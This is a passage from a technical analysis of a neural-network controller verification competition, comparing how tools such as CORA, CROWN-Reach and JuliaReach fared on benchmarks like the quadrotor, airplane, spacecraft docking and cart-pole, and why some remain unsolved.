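| Attitude control | ✓ 5.2 | ✓ 3.2 | ✗ 0.92 | ✓ 7.2 |
| Navigation, standard | ✓ 412 | ✓ 135 | – | ? |
| Navigation, robust | ✓ 2.3 | ✓ 22 | ✓ 33 | ✓ 7.6 |
| Airplane | ✗ 6.8 | ✗ 6.1 | – | ✗ 1.9 |
| Quadrotor | ✓ 33 | ✓ 3,466 | – | ? (9.5) |
| Spacecraft docking | ? 95 | – | – | ? (7.5) |
| Cart-pole | ? (227) | ? 6.5 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 19.5 ft/s | ✓ 0.22 | ✓ 0.28 | – | ✓ 0.02 |
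| VerticalCAS, middle, 22.5 ft/s | ✓ 0.13 | ✓ 0.39 | – | ✓ 0.001 |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 25.5 ft/s | ✗ 0.07 | ✗ 0.03 | – | ✗ 0.0003 |
| VerticalCAS, middle, 28.5 ft/s | ✗ 0.06 | ✗ 0.03 | – | ✗ 0.0003 |
| VerticalCAS, worst, 19.5 ft/s | ✓ 0.12 | ✓ 0.27 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, 22.5 ft/s | ✗ 0.06 | ✗ 0.20 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, 25.5 ft/s | ✗ 0.04 | ✗ 0.03 | – | – |
| VerticalCAS, worst, 28.5 ft/s | ✗ 0.03 | ✗ 0.04 | – | – |

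It is unclear whether immrax verified the attitude control benchmark, because the results table has a cross but the accompanying text says that it did.

For the original problems, with the network acting at fixed intervals, at least one tool verified 14 of the 23 instances and at least one falsified another 7. No tool verified or falsified the docking or cart-pole problem for the full set of initial states.

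At least two of CORA, CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach decided each of the 21 solved instances, and their verdicts never conflicted. This is good evidence that the verdicts are correct, since the three tools analyse the plants with different software. A mistake in the shared definition of a benchmark would still affect all three tools.

CROWN-Reach decided all 21 of these instances, CORA 20 and JuliaReach 15. However, eight of the 23 instances are VerticalCAS runs, which take less than half a second each and differ only in the descent rate and the pilot's choice. They include five of the seven falsified instances. Four of those five start at descent rates from which no controller could satisfy the specification, according to the earlier hand calculation.

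The tools verified 11 of the 15 instances outside VerticalCAS, falsified 2 and left 2 undecided. On these 15, CROWN-Reach has 13 results, CORA 12 and JuliaReach 11. JuliaReach trails by more in the full count mostly because its developers didn't analyse the four VerticalCAS cases with the worst acceleration.

### Why the verdicts have stopped changing

Sasaki and colleagues call the set of verdicts essentially unchanged from 2025. In the results tables, every verdict from the four returning tools is the same as in 2025.

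NNV's absence does not explain this, because other tools had also decided all 15 instances that NNV decided in 2025, including all eight VerticalCAS runs. The lack of new tools in 2026 may matter more. CORA and POLAR brought many of the new results in 2022, and CROWN-Reach did the same in 2024. However, immrax was new in 2025 and did not solve any instance that the other tools had left open.

The reuse of the suite is a better explanation. The tools that compute guaranteed sets had already decided the same 21 instances in 2024, so the total could rise by at most two in each of the following years. A tool could have become much more precise without changing this total.

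Individual tools could still improve. JuliaReach has no verdict for the full problem on eight instances, and CORA has none on three. CORA has returned "unknown" on the less robust double pendulum every year since 2024, each time after four to six seconds. Its developers may have had other priorities, since two other tools had already proved that instance.

Docking and cart-pole are the only evidence of a technical limit, because no tool has yet proved either for the full initial set with certainty. But two problems are too few to show where the limit lies, especially since they differ in many ways. The unchanged verdicts therefore mostly show that the suite has few unsolved problems left. Sasaki and colleagues suggest larger networks, richer plants and harder specifications for future editions.

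### How splitting solved the double pendulum

If a tool's first attempt at the double pendulum with the less robust controller is too coarse, it needs to split the box of states it follows. Without splitting, it has to follow the whole box, in which all four state variables range from 1.0 to 1.3, a range of 17 degrees for the angles.

The equations contain the angular velocities, whose squares vary from 1 to 1.69 within this box, in squared form. The best straight-line approximation of the square is off by up to 0.011. If a tool divides the velocity range into six parts, the error in each part falls to at most 0.0003, which is 36 times smaller.

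CROWN-Reach and JuliaReach both found a proof this way, but their developers chose quite different boxes:

| | CROWN-Reach | JuliaReach |
|---|---|---|
| Parts per angle | 5 and 5 | 2 and 2 |
| Parts per angular velocity | 3 and 3 | 3 and 6 |
| Width of a box in the two angles | 0.06 and 0.06 | 0.15 and 0.15 |
| Width of a box in the two velocities | 0.1 and 0.1 | 0.1 and 0.05 |
| Number of boxes | 225 | 72 |
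| Total time | 67 s | 825 s |

CROWN-Reach splits the angles more finely than the velocities, while JuliaReach does the opposite. Neither team claims that its split is the best or that fewer boxes would fail. The box counts therefore show how many boxes were enough for each tool, but they don't exactly measure its precision.

CROWN-Reach's twelvefold lead over JuliaReach could come entirely from running boxes in parallel. CROWN-Reach finishes a box every 0.3 s, while JuliaReach takes 11.5 s on average for each of its boxes, which are about three times as large in volume. But if CROWN-Reach kept all 64 cores busy for 67 s, each box used about 19 s of processor time, so it may not need less computation per box. If JuliaReach could spread its 72 boxes perfectly over 64 cores, it would need two rounds, or about 23 s.

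CORA stopped after 5.6 s on this instance, and its developers don't mention any splitting. At 5.6 s per box, CORA could process JuliaReach's 72 boxes one at a time in about 7 minutes and CROWN-Reach's 225 in 21 minutes. It is unknown whether either split would be fine enough for CORA, since the size of box that a tool can handle depends on its method.

For the single pendulum benchmark in 2025, NNV divided the two-dimensional initial set into 35 × 40 = 1,400 boxes and took 99 s. JuliaReach used 12 boxes. The CORA and CROWN-Reach teams report no splitting for that benchmark.

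CORA's results on the navigation task show that splitting the initial set can turn an "unknown" into a proof. In 2024, CORA stopped after 8 s without verifying the standard controller. In 2025, it split the set repeatedly and verified the same instance in 423 s.

The running times also support the earlier point that tools here often return "unknown" because they lack precision rather than time. In 2026, CORA's listed runs took 14 minutes in total, JuliaReach's took 16 and CROWN-Reach's took 62. Each tool's longest run ended in a proof, while CROWN-Reach's only "unknown" took 6.5 s.

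## The quadrotor and the airplane

The quadrotor and the airplane each have twelve state variables, twice as many as any other plant in the suite. At least one tool has verified the quadrotor for its full initial set in every edition since 2022. Every reported success on the airplane is a counterexample rather than a proof, so the competition's only evidence that tools can verify a plant of this size comes from the quadrotor.

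### The quadrotor's task

A quadrotor is a drone with four rotors. Its state variables start as follows:

| Group | State variables | Starting values |
|---|---|---|
| Position | north, east, altitude | −0.4 to 0.4 each |
| Velocity | forward, sideways, vertical | −0.4 to 0.4 each |
| Angle | roll, pitch, yaw | exactly 0 |
| Rotation rate | roll, pitch, yaw | exactly 0 |

Every 0.1 s, a network with three hidden layers of 64 sigmoid neurons each sets the lift and the torques for roll and pitch. It has to bring the altitude to between 0.94 and 1.06 and keep it there. The horizon is 5 s, or 50 control steps. Sasaki and colleagues don't state when the altitude must first be in that range, so on the most lenient reading it only has to be there at the end.

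The starting altitudes span a range of 0.8, and the final ones may span at most 0.12. The network therefore has to pull the trajectories together, and the tool has to prove that it does. While the drone is level and not rotating, its vertical motion follows

x₃′ = −x₆, x₆′ = −u₁ / 1.4

where x₃ is the altitude, x₆ is the vertical velocity (counted downwards), 1.4 is the mass and u₁ is the lift beyond what the drone needs to hover. Suppose the network gave every starting state the same lift. The differences in vertical velocity would then widen the range of altitudes by 0.8 every second. After 5 s it would be 4.8 wide, 40 times the width of the goal. As on TORA, the proof therefore depends on preserving the link between state and control.

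### Quadrotor results since 2022

The quadrotor entered the suite in 2022, and two tools verified it for the full initial set that year. The table combines results from the 2022, 2023 and 2025 reports by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues. The 2022 times come from the participants' own machines, and the others come from the shared server.

| Tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
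|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 3,943 s | verified, 358 s | verified, 30 s | verified, 33 s |
| POLAR | verified, 647 s | did not enter | did not enter | did not enter |
| CROWN-Reach | did not enter | did not enter | verified, 3,485 s | verified, 3,466 s |
| JuliaReach | smaller set only, 14 s | smaller set only, 11 s | smaller set only, 11 s | smaller set only, 9.5 s |
| NNV | not verified | not verified | unknown | did not enter |

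CROWN-Reach verified the quadrotor at its first attempt, in 2024. GoTube reached the same verdict that year, but only with its statistical guarantee.

CORA's time fell by a factor of 12 between 2023 and 2025 on the same server. Its developers tuned its parameters for 2025, which may explain much of this drop. The 11-fold drop from 2022 to 2023 is harder to interpret because both the hardware and CORA's treatment of the network changed.

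JuliaReach's proof covers starting positions and velocities within ±0.004 instead of ±0.4. Each of the six intervals is a hundredth of its original width, so covering the full set would require a trillion boxes of this size. At 9.5 s per box, verifying them all would take about 300,000 years on one processor core.

This figure probably exaggerates JuliaReach's weakness. Its developers have used the same ±0.004 since 2022, even though they have loosened the error tolerance from 10⁻⁸ to 0.1. The proof still succeeds with the looser tolerance, so a larger box may have been possible all along. They also do not report splitting the initial set on this benchmark, although they did for TORA and the double pendulum. JuliaReach would take about 2.7 hours to process 1,024 boxes, the number CROWN-Reach used, in sequence, but it is unknown whether boxes of that size would be small enough for it.

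### Why the tools differ so much

In 2026, CORA was about 100 times as fast as CROWN-Reach on the quadrotor. The most likely reason is that the two tools approximate the network differently.

CORA's developers reported in 2023 that they could not verify the quadrotor if they replaced every neuron's sigmoid function with a straight line plus an error. In 2022 they had used quadratic polynomials for the first hidden layer and straight lines for the others. From 2023 on, CORA refined the approximations automatically.

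By a hand calculation, the best straight line is off from the sigmoid function by up to 0.02 for inputs between 0 and 2, while the best quadratic is off by about 0.002. To match the quadratic's accuracy with straight lines, a tool would have to cut this range into about three parts. Doing that for several state variables would multiply the number of boxes.

The drawback of quadratics is that they can make the description of the set very long, since squaring an expression with n terms produces about n²/2 terms. This may be why CORA's proof took over an hour in 2022. But CORA needed only one set, and its developers could then work on speeding up the computation for that set.

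POLAR's settings also suggest that curvature matters here. Its developers used polynomials of order 4 for the neurons and 20 time steps per control step for the quadrotor, and they report no splitting. Order 2 and a single time step were enough for attitude control, whose network has the same number of layers and neurons.

Curvature widens the gap between CROWN-Reach's linear bounds on the network. Its developers narrowed the gap by splitting the initial set, but they split it very unevenly:

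| Starting variable | Parts | Width of each part |
|---|---|---|
| North position | 8 | 0.1 |
| East position | 8 | 0.1 |
| Altitude | 8 | 0.1 |
| Forward velocity | 2 | 0.4 |
| Sideways velocity | 1 | 0.8 |
| Vertical velocity | 1 | 0.8 |

This gives 8 × 8 × 8 × 2 = 1,024 boxes. Cutting all six variables into eight parts would have given 262,144 boxes, 256 times as many. At the same speed, the proof would have taken ten days instead of 58 minutes.

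Sasaki and colleagues don't explain the choice, but the plant's equations suggest a reason. The three position variables don't appear on the right-hand side of any equation, because the modeled drone flies the same way wherever it is. Its position can affect its later motion only through the network. Splitting the positions therefore helps by tightening the bounds on the network, and would barely help if those bounds were already tight.

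The velocities appear in the plant's equations, where they multiply the rotation rates and the sines and cosines of the angles. CROWN-Reach represents the plant with Taylor models, which can keep these products, so it has less need to split the velocities. The velocities are also inputs to the network, but the network's bounds are apparently good enough without finer splitting.

JuliaReach uses neither of these remedies on the quadrotor. Its zonotopes keep only linear relations within the network, its polynomials for the plant are linear in the state, and it propagates the whole initial set as one box. When the box is 100 times narrower, the error from replacing a smooth curve with a straight line falls by a factor of about 10,000, and the proof succeeds. NNV's star sets also keep only linear relations, and NNV never verified the quadrotor.

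The results of all five tools fit this explanation, but the tools differ in many other ways, and nobody has tested the explanation by changing only how a tool approximates the network.

### The airplane's task

The airplane's state variables are again three positions, three velocities, three angles and three rotation rates. The network receives all twelve and outputs three forces and three moments. The POLAR team's description from 2022 lists three hidden layers with 100, 100 and 20 ReLU neurons.

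The model is much simpler than a real airplane. The mass, gravity and all three moments of inertia equal 1, and the model has no separate aerodynamic forces because it assumes the network's forces include them. With these values, the rate of change of each rotation rate equals the corresponding moment. The angles and velocities still interact through sines, cosines and products.

The airplane's positions and rotation rates start at zero, and its velocities and angles start anywhere between 0 and 1. For 2 s, its sideways position and all three angles must stay between −1 and 1. The specification constrains four variables, compared with one for the quadrotor.

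The top corner of the initial set, where all velocities and angles equal 1, violates the specification. JuliaReach's developers report that the sideways position leaves its allowed range within seven control steps, or 0.7 s. In 2022 and 2023, when the limit was still ±0.5, it left within four steps.

According to the equations, the airplane already moves sideways at a speed of 1.27 at the top corner. At constant speed, it would pass 0.5 after 0.39 s and 1 after 0.79 s. To pass 1 within 0.7 s, it must average more than 1.4, so its sideways motion speeds up when the controller should be slowing it down. Doubling the limit gave the controller a few more control steps, but it still did not stop the drift.

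The pitch angle leaves its range even sooner. JuliaReach's developers noted in 2022 and 2023 that it does so immediately from the same corner, and they ignored this violation to get a less trivial result. The limits on the angles have not changed since.

### Why the airplane counterexample is weak evidence

Every tool that refuted the airplane specification did so from a single starting state or a small part of the initial set. The times, in seconds, come from the same four reports:

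| Tool | 2022 | 2023 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | 1.5 | 3.1 or 10.9 | 2.7 | 6.8 |
| POLAR | 0.10 | – | – | – |
| CROWN-Reach | – | – | 5.6 | 6.1 |
| JuliaReach | 9 | 4.8 | 4.7 | 1.9 |
| NNV | 7 | 42 | 36 | – |

Manzanas Lopez and colleagues give two different times for CORA in 2023, both short, and at least one must be a misprint. In 2026, CROWN-Reach took 6 s to refute the airplane specification and almost an hour to prove the quadrotor specification.

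A counterexample avoids nearly all the difficulties of a proof. It starts from a single state, so there is no initial uncertainty to grow. Each neuron receives one value rather than a range, so the tool doesn't have to approximate the activation function over an interval. No splitting is needed. For a guaranteed result, the tool still has to enclose the numerical error, but that error starts out tiny and can grow for only seven control steps. CORA's developers noted in 2023 that their computed set around the violating trajectory was so tight that it was barely visible in the plot.

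The state dimension then matters about as much as it does in an ordinary simulation, which can handle plants with thousands of variables. An engineer could show that a controller for such a plant is faulty, even with no method for verifying a correct one.

A starting state that leads to a violation was easy to find for the airplane, though it can be hard to find if violations are rare. CORA found one by random simulation. The top corner is also an obvious place to look, and six uncertain dimensions give only 64 corners, so a tool could simulate all of them very quickly.

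In 2020 ReachNN\* ran out of memory on the airplane with the whole initial set. Two years later POLAR, by several of the same developers, refuted the specification in a tenth of a second, starting from only the top corner of the set. POLAR used a better method, but it also didn't have to follow the whole set.

Even with an excellent controller, the tools probably could not prove the airplane benchmark safe as specified, because the angles may start at 1, which is also their upper limit. An over-approximation that exceeds the true set by a billionth in that direction overlaps the unsafe region. The tools add such margins almost everywhere, so they would return "unknown" at the first step. To test whether the tools can prove anything about this plant, the organisers would have to leave space between the initial set and the limits.

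### How far the quadrotor proof generalises

The quadrotor result is well supported. CORA, POLAR and CROWN-Reach all proved it for the full initial set, and each handles the network differently, so a bug in one tool would not explain their agreement. It is harder to say how much a result for one plant with one controller shows about other plants of the same size.

JuliaReach's result for the quadrotor's smaller initial set can be compared with its result for attitude control. The two benchmarks have networks of the same size, the same control period and six uncertain dimensions each, but the quadrotor has 12 state variables and attitude control has six. Their initial boxes are also similar in size, 0.01 wide in each uncertain dimension for attitude control and 0.008 for the reduced quadrotor. In 2026 JuliaReach needed 7.2 s for attitude control, which has 30 control steps, and 9.5 s for the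 reduced quadrotor, which has 50. The settings were looser for the quadrotor, so the times aren't strictly comparable. Still, doubling the number of state variables evidently did not make the computation unmanageable, and JuliaReach failed only when the initial set was 100 times as wide.

This suggests that having twelve state dimensions does not by itself prevent verification. But the quadrotor is easier to verify than one might expect for a system of that size.

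Only eleven of the quadrotor's twelve variables change. The yaw rate stays at exactly zero because the benchmark sets the yaw torque to zero and uses the same moment of inertia for roll and pitch.

The six variables that start at exactly zero also cause most of the plant's nonlinearity. The equations contain sines and cosines of the angles, and products of velocities and rotation rates. When all angles and rates are zero, the velocities just add to the positions, and the plant is linear in the uncertain variables. The nonlinear terms become important only as the network tilts the drone, which it does by different amounts for different starting states. If the drone could start with any tilt between −0.4 and 0.4 rad, tools would have to handle those terms from the first control step.

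The specification is also lenient, since it constrains only the altitude and not the horizontal position, heading or tilt. A tool still can't ignore these other variables completely. A tilt of 0.1 rad, or about 6 degrees, reduces the upward acceleration by 0.05 m/s². If the network did not correct for this, the drone would be 0.6 m too low after 5 s, which is five times the width of the goal. The tool therefore needs reasonable bounds on the tilt, but they can be much looser than a specification on all twelve variables would require.

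The added difficulty of verifying the quadrotor with twelve uncertain dimensions would depend on the tool. If CROWN-Reach had to split each of the six additional dimensions into two parts, it would need 64 times as many boxes, and the proof would take about two and a half days at the same speed. With eight parts each, it would take 29 years. CORA might avoid this growth because it doesn't need to split the set, but nobody has shown that its approximations would still be precise enough.

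The quadrotor proof is therefore good evidence that tools can verify plants with twelve state variables when at most six start uncertain and the specification leaves most of the twelve unconstrained. It is weak evidence for plants where all twelve start uncertain or must stay within tight limits. An airplane benchmark with a smaller initial set and a better controller would be a useful next test, because its specification constrains four variables and its angles start uncertain.

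## Spacecraft docking and cart-pole, the unsolved benchmarks

In 2026, spacecraft docking and cart-pole were the only benchmarks for which no tool found either a proof covering the full initial set or a counterexample. Both have four state variables, while the quadrotor has twelve. TORA and the unicycle also have four, and several tools have verified both, so state dimension doesn't explain the failures. The organisers attribute the docking failure to the form of the specification and the cart-pole failure to the control frequency. Both explanations are plausible, but each leaves out at least one difficulty that may matter more.

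### The docking task

One spacecraft, the deputy, flies near another, the chief, which stays passive. Sasaki and colleagues describe the deputy by its position and velocity in a plane, measured from the chief:

s_x″ = 3n² s_x + 2n s_y′ + u₁/12

s_y″ = −2n s_x′ + u₂/12

Here n = 0.001027 rad/s comes from the orbital motion, 12 kg is the deputy's mass, and u₁ and u₂ are the forces the network commands. The equations are linear. If distances are in metres, the orbital terms add less than 0.001 m/s² of acceleration at the start, so a deputy with its thrusters off moves in almost a straight line.

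The only strong nonlinearity is in the network, which was trained by reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards). The network has two hidden layers of 256 tanh neurons and runs once a second for 40 s. It has about 67,000 weights, more than any other controller in the suite whose size Sasaki and colleagues give, though they call it simple. The unicycle's network has nearly as many neurons but only about 3,000 weights, because it has a single hidden layer.

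Both position coordinates start between 70 and 106, and both velocities between −0.28 and 0.28. The deputy may therefore be approaching the chief, moving away or passing sideways. Throughout the 40 s, it must satisfy

speed ≤ 0.2 + 2n × distance

so it has to slow down as it gets closer. A deputy that obeys this limit travels about 20 m at most in 40 s. A proof would therefore cover only an early part of the approach and not the docking itself.

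### A margin of two per cent

The specification is tightest for a deputy that starts as close and as fast as the initial set allows. With both coordinates at 70, its distance is 70 × √2 = 99, and the limit is

0.2 + 2 × 0.001027 × 99 = 0.403

When both velocity components have magnitude 0.28, the spacecraft's speed is 0.28 × √2 = 0.396, which is 0.007, or about 2%, below the limit. The airplane benchmark has no slack, while cruise control starts with a gap at least 50% larger than required.

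The slack can also shrink quickly. By a hand calculation, a deputy that heads straight for the chief from this corner with its thrusters off breaks the limit after about 11 s, because the limit falls as the deputy gets closer. A braking force of about 0.008 N would prevent this, but a force of 0.09 N in the direction of travel would use up the slack within one control step. A tool therefore needs tight bounds on the network's output for these starting states and must keep them tight from one step to the next.

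Splitting the initial set into smaller boxes reduces the tool's errors, but however small the boxes are, some still contain a corner with a margin of 0.007.

### Docking results

The docking benchmark entered the suite in 2022, and no tool has verified it with certainty for the full initial set. The table gives the results since 2024, taken from the 2024 and 2025 reports by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues and the 2026 report by Sasaki and colleagues.

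| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | unknown, 80 s | unknown, 100 s | unknown, 95 s |
| JuliaReach | smaller set only, 4.0 s | smaller set only, 4.5 s | smaller set only, 7.5 s |
| GoTube | smaller set only, 54 s, statistical | did not enter | did not enter |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | did not enter |
| CROWN-Reach | no result | no result | no result |

The immrax team has not reported a docking result either. Outside the competition, CLIPPER also failed on this benchmark. The next section describes that test and POLAR-Express's docking problem.

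CORA's developers report that the simulations seem stable but the computed set "explodes over time". They show this in a plot of one position coordinate.

JuliaReach's proof covers all the starting positions but only velocities between −0.14 and 0.14. This halves two of the four starting ranges, so the proof covers a quarter of the starting set's volume. It also lowers the highest starting speed from 0.396 to 0.198, which raises the slack at the tightest corner to 0.205, 28 times its previous value.

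Four boxes of this size would cover the full initial set and take half a minute at 7.5 s each, so computing time is unlikely to be the obstacle for JuliaReach. But each of them would include a corner with the original 2% margin, whereas the box JuliaReach verified is well away from all the corners.

GoTube's developers could specify the problem only for an initial set with half the original radius. They don't say why, but the shape of GoTube's initial set may be one reason. GoTube starts from a ball instead of a box, and a ball stretched to enclose the whole docking box would extend beyond it between the corners. In the middle of the position range, it would include speeds of up to 0.56, where the limit is 0.46, so some initial states would already violate the specification.

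### The organisers' explanation for docking

In 2025, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues attributed the difficulty to the nonlinear specification, the only one in the competition. Sasaki and colleagues repeated this explanation in 2026.

A nonlinear specification can make a tool lose correlations between variables. The safe distance in cruise control is a linear formula, so a tool that uses zonotopes can evaluate it on the whole set and keep the link between distance and speed. For docking, a tool may have to bound speed and distance separately. Suppose that after 10 s an approaching deputy is 95 from the chief and has braked just enough to obey the limit of 0.395. Another deputy started from the same place but is moving away, still at 0.396, and is 103 from the chief, where the limit is 0.41. Both are safe, but a tool that combines the smaller distance with the higher speed finds a false violation.

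This loss would hardly matter if the margin were wider. The formula is also easy to evaluate on a box, where the highest speed and the smallest distance are both at corners and can occur together. JuliaReach proved the same nonlinear specification on its smaller set, so the specification is hard mainly when the margin is this thin.

The form of a specification can't make the computed positions explode, so the network is a more likely cause of CORA's failure. CORA has to approximate 512 tanh neurons over a position range of 36 in each direction, and the errors go into the commanded force. By a hand calculation, a constant error of 0.1 N would change the velocity by 0.33 over 40 s and the position by about 7. The network would normally correct such a drift, but CORA's computed positions reflect that correction only if the tool preserves the link between state and force.

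The width of the position range can't be the whole explanation, at least for JuliaReach, which handled the full range. But its reduced initial set has both a better margin and a smaller range of velocities, so the result doesn't show which of these made the proof possible. Raising the speed limit by 0.1 while keeping the full initial set would test this directly. If JuliaReach then succeeded, the margin would be its main problem. If CORA's set still exploded, neither the margin nor the specification could be the reason. The competition reports don't mention such a test.

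### The cart-pole task

In the current cart-pole benchmark, which dates from 2024, a cart moves along a rail to keep a pole upright. The state consists of the cart's position x₁ and velocity x₂, and the pole's angle from upright x₃ and angular velocity x₄. With the benchmark's values filled in, the equations are

x₁′ = x₂, x₂′ = 2f, x₃′ = x₄, x₄′ = 30.6 sin x₃ − 6.25 f cos x₃ − 0.2 x₄

where f is the network's output. The network receives the sine and cosine of the angle instead of the angle itself, together with the other three state variables.

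The cart's position and the pole's angle start between −0.1 and 0.1, so the pole can initially lean by up to 5.7 degrees. The two velocities start between −0.05 and 0.05. The network runs every 0.02 s for 10 s, or 500 control steps.

From 8 s on, which covers the last 100 control steps, the cart's position and the pole's angle and angular velocity must all stay within ±0.001. The cart can therefore be at most 1 mm from the middle of the rail, and the pole can lean by at most 0.06 degrees.

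The specification therefore requires the ranges of position and angle to become 100 times narrower, and the computed set has to shrink with them. In the simple growth model from earlier, with λ = 0.98, the width settles at 50 times the error that each step adds, so that error would have to stay below 0.00004 for the set to fit into a target 0.002 wide. On TORA with the ReLU controller, by comparison, the state only has to remain inside a box 4 wide.

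### Cart-pole results

| Tool | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| CORA | smaller set only, 26 s | smaller set only, 241 s | smaller set only, 227 s |
| CROWN-Reach | unknown, 6.2 s | unknown, 6.4 s | unknown, 6.5 s |
| GoTube | verified, 40 s, statistical | did not enter | did not enter |
| NNV | unknown | unknown | did not enter |
| JuliaReach | no result | no result | no result |

CROWN-Reach's results for 2025 and 2026 list cart-pole as "Balancing", a name that doesn't appear in the benchmark definitions. The 2024 table confirms that they are the same benchmark, because its "CartPole" entry has the same place in the list, the same verdict and almost the same running time.

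Only GoTube has a positive result for the full initial set, and that result is statistical. CORA's 2026 proof is certain but covers only 40% of the original range in each of the four dimensions, or about 2.6% of the volume (0.4⁴ = 0.0256).

CORA's proof here seems to cover a much larger set in 2025 than in 2024, which the verdicts don't show. The 2025 set is 0.08 wide in position. Manzanas Lopez and colleagues don't give the size of CORA's smaller set for 2024, but the position axis of the accompanying plot covers only about 0.02. The larger set may be why the proof takes nine times as long.

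CORA might be able to verify the remaining 97% of the volume by splitting it into smaller boxes. Cutting each dimension into three parts gives 81 boxes, each slightly smaller than the one CORA has already verified. At 227 s per box, they would take about five hours in sequence, or less in parallel. This estimate could be too optimistic, because the outer boxes start farther from upright, where the controller has less room for error. CORA's developers used splitting to prove the navigation task, but they don't report trying it on cart-pole. CROWN-Reach's team doesn't mention splitting for cart-pole either, and the tool's run stopped after a few seconds.

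### The organisers' explanation for cart-pole

Sasaki and colleagues suggest that the sets the tools compute become too large because the control steps are so frequent. In the 2024 edition, Manzanas Lopez and colleagues drew the same conclusion because only GoTube could verify the benchmark.

GoTube's success supports the idea that accumulated errors are the problem, since its developers say its method avoids them. But it doesn't show that the frequency causes these errors, which could also come from the pole's instability.

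According to the equations, a small lean doubles about every 0.13 s if the cart doesn't react. It would grow by 11% per control step and by a factor of about 4 × 10²³ over the full 10 s. The single pendulum is also unstable, but its pull away from upright is weaker and its horizon is only 1 s, so its lean would grow at most fourfold without control.

The network counteracts this growth, and a tool has to prove this for every state in the set. If the tool doesn't track how the cart's response depends on the pole's lean, its set grows by at least 11% per step. This kind of growth depends on the horizon in seconds, so a control period of 0.1 s would not reduce the factor of 4 × 10²³.

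The computed set probably also can't shrink back once it grows past a certain width. Sasaki and colleagues give the cart's "acceleration magnitude" as 2 m/s², which suggests that f stays between −1 and 1. If so, the cart can't right a pole that is at rest and leaning more than about 0.2 rad (12 degrees). The initial set extends to 0.1 rad, so if the computed set doubles in width before the network's corrections take effect, it includes states from which the pole must fall, and it can only keep growing.

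CORA's result on the smaller set fits this explanation. The tool follows the set through all 500 control steps, and the set ends inside the target, so 500 steps at this frequency are not prohibitive in themselves. On a smaller set, CORA preserves more of the link between the pole's lean and the controller's response, so the set can shrink during most steps and a long horizon makes verification only slightly harder.

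The frequency may still contribute, because the tool approximates the network 500 times and adds some error each time. To separate the two causes, developers could report when their sets become too large. If this happens within the first 50 steps, the length of cruise control's horizon, the total of 500 steps would not be the main reason for the failure. If the sets shrink for several seconds and then miss the narrow target, the error added at each step would be the more likely cause. The reports don't include these times for the full initial set.

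### What simulations show about the two controllers

For docking, CORA's developers found no violation in their random simulations, and JuliaReach's developers write that simulations indicate a correct controller.

But random simulations hardly test the states where docking is most likely to fail. By a rough hand calculation, only about one random start in 100,000 has a slack below 0.02, so even a few thousand runs would almost certainly miss them. Simulating from the corners with the least slack would take seconds, and a single violation would falsify the benchmark. The reports don't say whether anyone has tried this. If the deputy stayed below the limit from all of these corners, that would be encouraging but not a proof.

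For cart-pole, the reports make no similar statement about simulations from the full initial set. CROWN-Reach searches for counterexamples by sampling and returned "unknown" instead of "falsified", so it presumably found none. GoTube's result also suggests that there are none. CORA's proof shows that the controller can settle within the tiny target, at least from starting states near upright, but no one has proved that it does so from every permitted lean.

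## Tests that change the controller, the time model or the tester

The two versions of the navigation task differ only in how their controllers were trained, so a gap between their results can't come from the number of state variables or control steps.

### Two controllers for one robot

The robot's state consists of its position (x, y), its heading θ and its speed v:

x′ = v cos θ, y′ = v sin θ, θ′ = u₁, v′ = u₂

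The network sets the turning rate u₁ and the acceleration u₂, both between −1 and 1. The robot starts at rest near the point (3, 3), and after 6 s both coordinates must be between −0.5 and 0.5. The obstacle fills the square from 1 to 2 in both coordinates, so it blocks the straight line to the goal.

The standard controller is trained with ordinary reinforcement learning, which adjusts the network's weights based on what happens at individual states. Training for the robust controller instead represents the uncertainty about each state as a set and updates the weights using the whole set. Sasaki and colleagues write that this method was first developed for supervised learning and later applied to reinforcement learning.

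Training on sets can favour networks whose output changes little across a small set, and such networks are easier to verify. In an invented example, a network's turning rate changes by 5 for every unit of position. Across a set of positions 0.2 wide, its commands span a range of 1, and a tool that tracks only ranges must allow for headings that differ by 0.2 rad after one control step. If the turning rate changed by only 0.5 per unit, the headings would differ by 0.02 rad. The steepness term in the immrax developers' bound on the growth of a set, described earlier, represents the same effect.

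The table gives the results for both controllers. NNV's results are from the 2025 report by Manzanas Lopez and colleagues, and the others are from 2026.

| Tool | Standard controller | Robust controller |
|---|---|---|
| CORA | verified, 412 s, repeated splitting | verified, 2.3 s |
| CROWN-Reach | verified, 135 s, 640 boxes | verified, 22 s, 25 boxes |
| JuliaReach | not verified | verified, 7.6 s |
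| NNV | not verified | verified, 405 s, with splitting |
| immrax | no result | verified with continuous feedback, 33 s, 225 boxes |

CORA needed 181 times as long for the standard controller as for the robust one. CROWN-Reach needed only six times as long, but the difference in computation was larger because it analyses boxes in parallel. It used 25 boxes for the robust controller, each 0.04 by 0.04 in position, and the server's 64 cores can analyse these all at once. For the standard controller it used 640 boxes, each 0.005 by 0.0125, which need ten rounds.

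The robust controller was also faster to verify when Akinwande and colleagues converted the task to discrete time. CORA took 265 s for the standard controller and 7.4 s for the robust one, and their own tool, CLIPPER, took 865 s and 106 s.

State dimension by itself is therefore a poor measure of difficulty. Both versions of the navigation task have four state variables, and only two of them are uncertain at the start. CORA spent 12 times as long on the standard version as on the quadrotor, even though the quadrotor has twelve state variables and 50 control steps, compared with 30 steps for the navigation task.

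The comparison has only one network per training method, so it can't show how large the gap usually is. Two networks trained by the same method from different random weights might also differ. The two controllers may take different routes past the obstacle, and a route close to it leaves less room for over-approximation. Sasaki and colleagues don't say whether the robust controller drives as well as the standard one in other respects. But the robust controller was easier for every tool that analysed both, so the advantage doesn't depend on one way of representing sets.

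An engineer who can still choose the controller may gain more from retraining it than from a better verifier. CORA's developers had to add repeated splitting to verify the standard controller, while the robust one needed none.

### When the network acts continuously

The tool immrax analyses a system in which the network reacts to the state at every instant instead of at fixed intervals, so a proof for this system doesn't formally apply to the original one.

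The two systems can differ a lot within a single control step. TORA's two reaching controllers can command a torque of up to 11 and hold it for 0.5 s. By hand calculation, that torque can turn the arm an extra 1.4 rad (79 degrees) before the network runs again. With continuous feedback, the torque would change as soon as the arm moved. TORA's verdict is the same for both systems, probably because it is mainly the spring that moves the cart.

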